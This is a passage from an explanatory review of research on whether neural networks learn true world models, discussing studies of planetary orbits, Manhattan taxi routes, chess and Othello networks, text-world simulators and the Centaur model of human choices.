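and case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% if people stay infectious for ten days and under 5% if they do so for two. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by starting from a guess at D and improving it step by step. The forecast they ended up with depended on the guess.

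In an underspecified problem, a model with the right structure may be among the most accurate, but training may return a different one. The failure in the pneumonia study was different, because the most accurate models there had to include the misleading pattern about asthma.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on photographs held back from training, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the clean photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was 19.7%, however, so most of the drop in accuracy was common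 to all 50 copies.

The seed mattered more in a test of language. The researchers trained 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are, all about equally accurate. They then checked, for several professions, whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, so some relied on gender much more than others.

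Different behaviour doesn't reveal how the networks differ inside. To look for internal differences, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, to sort 16 numbers. All of them learned to do it perfectly. Each network had two attention layers, which gather information from other parts of the input. When the researchers removed the second layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. Training had produced two different methods, depending on the starting weights. Only the networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists.

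Gatmiry and colleagues trace part of the difference to how close together the numbers are. If the numbers run from 1 to 512, 16 random ones are about 30 apart on average, while those in a list of all 512 are 1 apart. The networks that relied on one layer couldn't sort consecutive numbers even in short lists, but such lists hardly ever came up in training or testing. Preferring the simpler method would have been a mistake for sorting, but the simpler networks did better on long lists when the task was to find the smallest number, so simplicity isn't a dependable guide.

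### Orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law explains Kepler's ellipses and also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained only to predict the positions of planets would learn Newton's law.

They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² > 0.9999).

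By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If the planet moves twice as far away, the force falls to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning that they continued its training on examples of this new task. A network that had been calculating something like gravity all along should have needed only a few examples, but the predictions were poor. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

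F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

and this was one of three that left out distance altogether. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison was a little unfair to the network, because the orbits contained almost no information about one of the two masses in the formula. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, since a heavier planet is pulled harder but also takes more force to move. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network had only to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend noticeably on both masses. The formula was still wrong, with the force shrinking exponentially as distance grew.

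In a much smaller test, they gave three chatbots from 2025 the positions of planets in five solar systems and 10 of 450 forces, then asked for the rest without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the chatbots' training text must have included Newton's law many times. This test can't distinguish a failure to apply the law from a failure to recognize that it was relevant.

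### The inductive bias probe

A network might have learned parts of the process other than force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It examines how the network generalizes from a few examples of a new task and, despite its name, doesn't read the network's internal activity.

The investigator first specifies a world model, here a rule that assigns a state to every input. In one experiment, a marker starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and the input is a series of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end on the second square, so they are in the same state. The investigator gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs, and records its predictions for other inputs. After doing this with 100 sets of labels, the investigator calculates two scores:

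- *Respecting states* measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- *Distinguishing states* measures how often two inputs in different states get different predictions.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network whose output was always 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them.

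A transformer trained on moves along the row always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network's predictions with those of a method that received the true state. The network often treated similar states differently and very different states alike.

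These scores are hard to interpret. A transformer with random weights, which had never processed an Othello game, scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as high as the trained one. Yet the trained one was far better at learning new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into a ratio and report that networks with higher ratios do better on such tasks. However, they give the correlations without a sign, and their published figures imply that higher ratios went with lower accuracy, with correlations from about −0.5 to −0.96. Much of this negative correlation is due to one untrained network. The probe does show that the networks generalize in ways that don't follow the board, but it is not yet a dependable measure of how much a network has learned.

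### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

Networks trained on Othello may generalize by the legal moves rather than by the board, since predicting legal moves is most of what their training rewards. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. In those cases, the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

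The distinguishing score shows the same tendency. The transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network scored higher on the first kind of pair.

An ideal predictor couldn't merge two boards just because they have the same legal moves now, since their legal moves may differ later, which would put them in different causal states. The trained networks' top choices were legal more than 99% of the time, so the networks probably retained more information about the board than they used in the new tasks. Other researchers have studied whether the internal activity of Othello networks represents the board, which is a separate question from how those networks generalize.

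Rewarding an agent's actions doesn't necessarily make it learn the true mechanism. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three types of agent with a built-in component for predicting the results of their actions, using simple simulated tasks such as controlling a pole on a moving cart. They had this component predict several steps ahead and compared the result with the internal state the agent reached by observing what actually happened. Two of the three types could earn high rewards even when the predictions became inaccurate after only a few steps. Agents that received only images lost track of the pole within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

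Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that other parts of an agent, such as the part that chooses actions, may make up for the bad predictions. The results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can pursue a wide range of long goals, because the agents in this study had to succeed at only one task.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. One problem was the division of coordinates into bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each token, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the sun. The network has to learn which bins are close together during training. In the finished network, linear functions of these lists recovered the coordinates with an R²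 of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found worked less well. When a network predicts a long path, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

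The improved network still didn't represent forces precisely. When its input was 100 past positions, linear functions of its internal activity recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that it worked as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. When they cut the input to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

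Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the force determines how the motion changes. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet at (1, 0) accelerates toward the sun at a rate of 1, and Δt is 0.2, so the last term is (−0.04, 0). For a planet on a circular orbit that was previously at (0.980, −0.199), the formula gives the next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

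The force is not a linear function of position, so if a linear function can recover it this precisely from the network, the network has done most of the calculation. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the forces by changing them inside it, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network failed. Their simulations were also much simpler, with a single planet and a sun whose mass was always the same, so the network can't have learned how force depends on mass. If the sun's mass had varied, as it did in the original data, two positions would not have been enough, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three.

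### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), argues that the test was at fault. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear function to estimate the forces from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear function of the raw positions, so the network had contributed a good deal. After the researchers fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation fell to 0.05.

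Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and of distance from the sun. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and they think training on such narrow data led the network to learn shortcuts.

This is good evidence that a network can fail after fine-tuning even if it previously contained the relevant information. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law, since the estimates were off by about 25% on average. The two studies also measure different things. Internò and colleagues showed that people who already have the true forces can use them to extract approximate forces from the network. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network handles a new task, and a network that loses information about distance while learning about forces has no strong tendency to build on what it had learned before.

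### Design choices and the questions a model must answer

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple, general biases that require little knowledge of the law. That description fits smooth coordinates and resistance to noise, which would suit almost any moving object. The limit of two positions is much more specific, and they chose it because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Investigators who didn't know the law could try inputs of many lengths, but if they chose the most accurate network they would miss the right length, because the network with 100 positions predicted better. The two-step formula more than doubles random errors in the latest positions, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages them out. As in regression with scarce data, the best predictor was not the one closest to the underlying law. The investigators would also have to know about forces to look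 for them in the network.

Newton's law implies that a single planet orbiting a heavy sun follows an ellipse, so both descriptions of the orbits are true. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that world models are not unique and points out that people can predict the flight of a ball without using Newton's equations. Liu also suggests that the network of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's model. That goes beyond the evidence, which comes from the redesigned networks. The original network didn't have an accurate map of space, and its five force formulas were false under both descriptions.

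Which true description counts as "the" mechanism depends on the questions it has to answer. To predict where an undisturbed planet will be next year, we need to know only its elliptical orbit and how its speed varies along it. But if a collision raises the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by half, the planet escapes, since that takes only about 41% more speed, and its old orbit no longer predicts its position. Newton's law gives the right answer before and after the collision, which makes it more autonomous in Haavelmo's sense. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that calculate forces will perform better on unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

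Training on more kinds of questions might make the choice less arbitrary. Liu suggests including chaotic systems, where continuing a curve doesn't work but Newton's laws still apply. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove in *When do neural networks learn world models?* that, under mild assumptions, networks trained on many tasks can recover the hidden variables behind their data if they are biased toward low-degree functions, in which only a few variables interact at a time. The result is sensitive to the network's architecture, so even with many tasks, the learning method needs a suitable inductive bias.

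## Whether correct outputs show that the right states were learned

Testing a network on new tasks takes further training, so investigators often start by counting how many of a finished network's outputs obey the rules of the process. If nearly all its chess moves are legal, they may conclude that it keeps track of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a high rate of legal moves is not enough to establish this. The result is early and comes mostly from small networks that they or others had trained for the purpose, but the logic applies to a model of any size.

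### Valid and almost valid

The study covers deterministic finite automata, which are processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each token leads to. A model *recovers* such a process if, after every valid sequence, the model can generate exactly the continuations that the rules allow. This standard does not depend on how probable each continuation is.

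A model achieves recovery if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to all the allowed next tokens and to no others. A longer continuation is a chain of single tokens, so the model can generate it exactly when the rules allow every step.

Getting almost every token right is not enough. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a stacking game based on Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns and carry on until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is the number of disks in each column. Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If a column holds 1,000 disks, there are 1,001⁷ combinations of column heights, and 1,000⁷ of them have no full column. Whatever the model chooses is therefore legal in at least

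(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

of all states, although it has no information about the board. With columns of six disks, as in the ordinary game, the figure would be only 34%. The high score comes from a game in which it is hard to make a mistake.

### Telling two states apart

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, helps explain why the token-by-token test can fail to detect differences between states. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of them there is some continuation that the rules allow from one but not the other, though it may be long. Suppose two boards are the same except that the first column has room for three more disks on one and five on the other. The same next moves are legal on both. The difference appears only after three more disks go into that column, when a fourth is legal on just one board. If a column has room for 1,000 disks, it takes 1,000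 moves to tell an empty column from one that holds a single disk.

Causal states are based on the same idea, but they depend on the probability of each future, not just on whether the rules allow it.

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two measures, which resemble the two scores of the inductive bias probe but need no further training:

- *Compression* takes two different sequences that lead to the same state. The score is the share of such pairs after which the model accepts the same continuations.
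- *Distinction* takes sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences between their continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so the researchers counted a token as accepted only if its probability was above 1%. The model that ignores the board would score perfectly on compression but zero on distinction recall.

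### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In the main experiment, the taxi study, networks learned to give directions in New York. The city's taxi commission publishes where rides start and end but not the routes, so the researchers generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

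All three could navigate. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. The state here is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. The new measures gave a much less favourable picture of how well the networks tracked them:

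| | Shortest routes | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is valid | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
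| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

For the detours, the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and let it continue. They made sure a route to the destination still existed.

The low distinction scores partly reflect the training data. A shortest route never includes a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so a network that matched such routes perfectly would reject these turns, and the measure would count that as an error. The training data is a weaker explanation for the failures after detours. After a detour, the network needed only a valid route from the new intersection to the same destination, and it could nearly always find one when a trip began there. It seems to have relied on the route so far rather than the taxi's current location.

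The type of route also seems to matter more than the amount of data. The network trained on routes with traffic had 1.7 billion tokens, about 14 times as many as the one trained on plain shortest routes, but did no better on detours. The random walks made up the largest dataset, at 4.7 billion tokens, but they also include turns and approaches that efficient drivers avoid, so they contain far more information about which streets exist.

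The program that reconstructed a street map from each network's directions kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route required one. The impossible streets on the random-walk network's map included some labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain these streets, the researchers inserted such errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

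However, that map came from the network that coped best with detours. This reconstruction can therefore produce an incoherent map from a network that finds its way around the city even when every tenth turn goes wrong.

Two Othello networks showed a similar contrast, though they had scored almost the same on the older tests. The one trained on championship games scored poorly on both measures and failed immediately when the researchers imposed unexpected moves. The one trained on artificial games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after such moves.

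Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a model can solve the puzzles without handling partial information consistently.

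### Chess against an opponent that looks for errors

The compression and distinction scores depend on the 1% threshold, which is somewhat arbitrary. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a simpler criterion that doesn't need the threshold. They call a chess network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. A sound network need not allow every legal move, so soundness is easier to achieve than recovery. The theorem on generating from a language without identifying it suggests that a learner could achieve soundness from examples alone.

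Twenty-four networks with 86 million parameters each were trained on lists of chess moves. On test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a network would make 75 moves without an illegal one about 83% of the time if its errors were independent.

Each network then played Black against a program that always picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The games started from 1,000 openings in the network's own training data. Against a network trained in the ordinary way on ten million random games, the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games. Against one trained on 16 million games between people, it succeeded in fewer than 40%.

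The second network looked much sounder, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was only because it had learned to choose sensible moves as well as legal ones, which kept its games in familiar positions. They replaced the openings with random legal moves. After ten such moves by each player, the program succeeded in 67% of games, and after thirty, in 86%. The rules of chess had not changed, so a network that had fully learned them and could follow the board would have been unaffected.

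Many networks also broke down suddenly when a game went past 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board, but the cause may be unrelated to chess. Networks of this design learn a separate list of numbers for each place in a sequence, and the lists for places beyond the end of the longest training game are never trained.

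An illegal move also doesn't reveal which part of the process the network got wrong. The networks receive only a list of moves, so they are in effect playing blindfold. A person who knows the rules may still make an illegal move in a blindfold game after forgetting where a bishop is. The experiment shows that these networks sometimes fail to track the state or apply the rules correctly, but it can't distinguish an error about where a bishop is from an error about how bishops move.

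### Simulating a household in words

Larger language models can do much better in some artificial worlds. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters to replace the program that runs a text environment. In ALFWorld, one such environment, an agent does household tasks by typing commands and reading the responses. Given the commands and responses so far, the model has to predict the next response and whether the task is complete. This is harder than naming a legal move, because the right response can depend on much earlier commands. If the agent put an apple in the fridge ten steps ago, the response to opening the fridge should mention the apple.

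The seven-billion-parameter model's predictions matched the real response exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% of the time in SciWorld, an environment for school science experiments. In both, the model started with a full description of the hidden state, such as what was in closed drawers. In WebShop, an imitation shopping site, the figure was 79%. In TextWorld, a text adventure where the model had no such description, it was 71%, which understates the model's accuracy because different wordings can describe the same situation. Word overlap is also a poor measure, since changing "open" to "closed" leaves most of the words the same but may make everything that follows wrong. *MemWM* (2026), a later study of such simulators, treats both measures as inadequate and compares the states that the texts describe.

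Errors can build up even at these rates. If each response in SciWorld had an independent 98.6% chance of being right, a run of 30 would have only about a 66% chance of being entirely right. Li and colleagues therefore let agents work inside the simulation and then repeated their actions in the real environment. On average, the agents' success rate with the repeated actions was 96% of their normal rate in ALFWorld and 91% in SciWorld, but only 67% in WebShop, where the model couldn't predict what a search would return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, one agent's figure rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This comparison is loose, because two success rates can agree even if the successes are on different tasks.

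The simulation was least reliable for weak agents. Its training data came from GPT-4o, a fairly capable model that seldom tried the odd actions weaker agents took. In one SciWorld experiment, training on the actions of four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, from 49% to 81%. As with the taxis, training only on sensible behaviour was a poor way to learn how the environment responds to other behaviour.

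In ALFWorld, agents also succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment when the rooms had new layouts or were of new types. This is good evidence that the model had learned rules that apply to new households, rather than just repeating old ones. But the case is a favourable one, because the environment has a fairly small set of fixed rules and the agents, unlike the hostile chess program, were trying to finish their tasks rather than make the model fail.

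### Centaur and ten million human choices

In all these cases, someone could check the outputs against known rules, but nobody has written down the process that produces human choices. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, and called the resulting model Centaur.

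They held back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. The losses are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the models typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. However, those models were at a disadvantage because each used a single set of parameters for everybody, while psychologists usually fit them to individuals.

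Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. The data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure. In a version about magic carpets, Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the psychologists' model. In a gambling task with three options, Centaur's typical probability was 66%. The rival model's was only 38%, hardly better than guessing, because the researchers had fitted it to a task with two options. Fine-tuning also improved predictions for logical reasoning problems, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

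### Predicting from habit

People tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate, so a model can predict their choices fairly well without using information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. Centaur still beat the specialized models after Xie and Zhu removed the task information. On other tasks, they removed the history of choices, and Centaur did worse than the specialized models.

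Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and changed their text in three ways. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer "J", or removed everything except the choices. Centaur's predictions got worse each time, but were still better than the psychologists' models' predictions on all four tasks after the first two changes, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

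The test with only the choices is strong evidence that habits account for much of Centaur's success. The order to answer "J" is a weaker test, because Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to follow instructions. If the record shows somebody pressing "I" half the time despite the order, a good model should predict that the person will keep ignoring it, and switching to "J" would make the prediction wrong.

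Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's supporters but have not refuted the wider programme. They tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with the text intact. Ding told Live Science that the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

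### Letting the model choose for itself

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, because the predictor can keep using the person's earlier choices to correct itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switch without warning halfway through.

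Suppose a player uses the better machine for 50 rounds, takes 5 more to notice that the other machine has become better, and uses that one for the last 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If the model plays the game itself, it never leaves its first machine and wins about 50 of the 100 rounds, while the player wins about 77. The model predicts the player's choices very accurately but cannot learn from rewards, which is what the game tests.

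Centaur showed some of the same weakness. It predicted choices simulated with a standard learning rule better than plain Llama did. But when each model made its own choices, Llama adapted to the switch more convincingly, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

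The evidence conflicts on a third task, which measures how much people explore when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task and reported that its rewards and exploration were similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option and found that the number of choices remaining had little effect, although it clearly affects people. Whether a model appears to match people can therefore depend on which summaries of behaviour investigators check.

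The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur further outside its training data. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a Science news story (O'Grady, 2025), reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in their tests, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also get it to give reaction times of one millisecond. These failures resemble those of the taxi networks under detours. Limited memory is part of the process that produces human choices, but it has little effect on predictions when people don't have to remember much. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and that its developers never tested it severely.

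A good fit to behaviour may not require training on people's choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, described the task about spaceships and carpets to language models without Centaur's training. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If such different systems fit equally well, the fit can't show that any of them works as people do.

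### Using a predictor to look for a mechanism

Some critics of Centaur attack a stronger claim than its developers now make. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), an early draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published paper toned this down. The published paper describes turning the model into a theory as the next step. Binz has said that other researchers need to validate the model and, as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that the present version is probably the worst there will ever be.

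Binz and colleagues' best argument is an example of how a good predictor can be used. In one experiment, people chose between two products after reading ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula left a good deal unexplained.

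They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but a more reliable expert's support. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, and the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites this work as a way to get from accurate prediction to better explanatory models.

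This use of Centaur doesn't require it to work like a mind, so the 256 digits don't count against it. The reliance on habit is a more serious concern. When Centaur predicts a choice from earlier ones, the gap between its score and a theory's may exist only because people tend to repeat themselves, and psychologists could waste time looking for a subtler reason. But in the product experiment, the gap led to a short formula that they can test without Centaur, for example by changing which expert is the most reliable and seeing whether people's choices change accordingly.

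## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can seldom tell from a network's outputs alone how it produced them, but they can also record every number the network calculates and change any of these numbers while it runs. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because even a small network produces thousands of them for each word or move, and nothing indicates what each one represents.

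### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a probe, a simple function (in most cases linear) trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. To find out whether a chess network represents the white queen's location, researchers would record its activity in many positions, label each position with the queen's square, train the probe on some of the positions and test it on the rest.

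If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the information in an easily readable form. But training may not have put it there, since even a network with random weights preserves much of its input. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network. They also repeat the test with shuffled labels, and if the probe still does well, it must be fitting noise.

To check whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activity until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the output changes to match. A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may hold the information in a form nobody has thought to look for.

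### The board inside Othello-GPT

All of this came up in the best-known case, which began in 2022 with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change several squares, but the list of moves records only the square where the new disc was placed.

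Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only the list of moves, written as arbitrary symbols. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another one after removing every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. Its error rate was 0.02%.

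Linear probes for the colour of each square did badly, with error rates of at least 20% for the trained network and about 27% for an untrained one. The researchers then used small neural networks as probes, which reduced the error rate to 1.7% for the trained network but left it at about 26% for the untrained one.

Next, they altered the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. The method worked at least as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network can't have memorized the legal moves for those boards, so it must calculate legal moves at least partly from its representation of the board.

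The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read the wrong quantity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then m × t, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes reached 99.6% accuracy. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. Errors in the network's predictions then averaged 0.10.

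Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and this network failed when Vafa and colleagues imposed unexpected moves on it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take that failure as a sign that a network can have a nearly perfect internal board and still rely on memorized patterns. However, even the most accurate of the 2022 probes misread 9.4% of squares in this network, or about six per board, so it might have failed because it often lost track of the discs.

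Networks trained on two games at once have apparently learned one representation of a board and used it for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained such networks in *MetaOthello*. In one experiment, both games had the ordinary rules but used different symbols for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 would mean identical. After the researchers rotated one set to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. In other experiments, the two games had different rules for capturing discs. Directions from one game could alter the network's internal board in the second game almost as well as the second game's own directions.

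Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure within the board. An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead combines a vector for the square with a vector for its content. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probe.

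Much of that saving comes from needing only two directions to distinguish three contents, which alone reduces the count to two-thirds and doesn't depend on the board. The squares contribute less, since the probe still needed 52 dimensions to describe 64 of them. The square vectors form a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board appear in order, although nobody gave the network or the probe this order.

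### Many small rules

A person would follow a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers and games last up to 60 moves, so it has to compute the current board some other way.

Neurons with very narrow rules seem to do much of the computation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one that other researchers had found the year before. If the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts the network's representation of the board toward giving B4, C4 and D4 to the player who has just moved. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 may well have captured that line. But the move may have captured discs only in another direction, and then other parts of the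 network have to correct the mistake.

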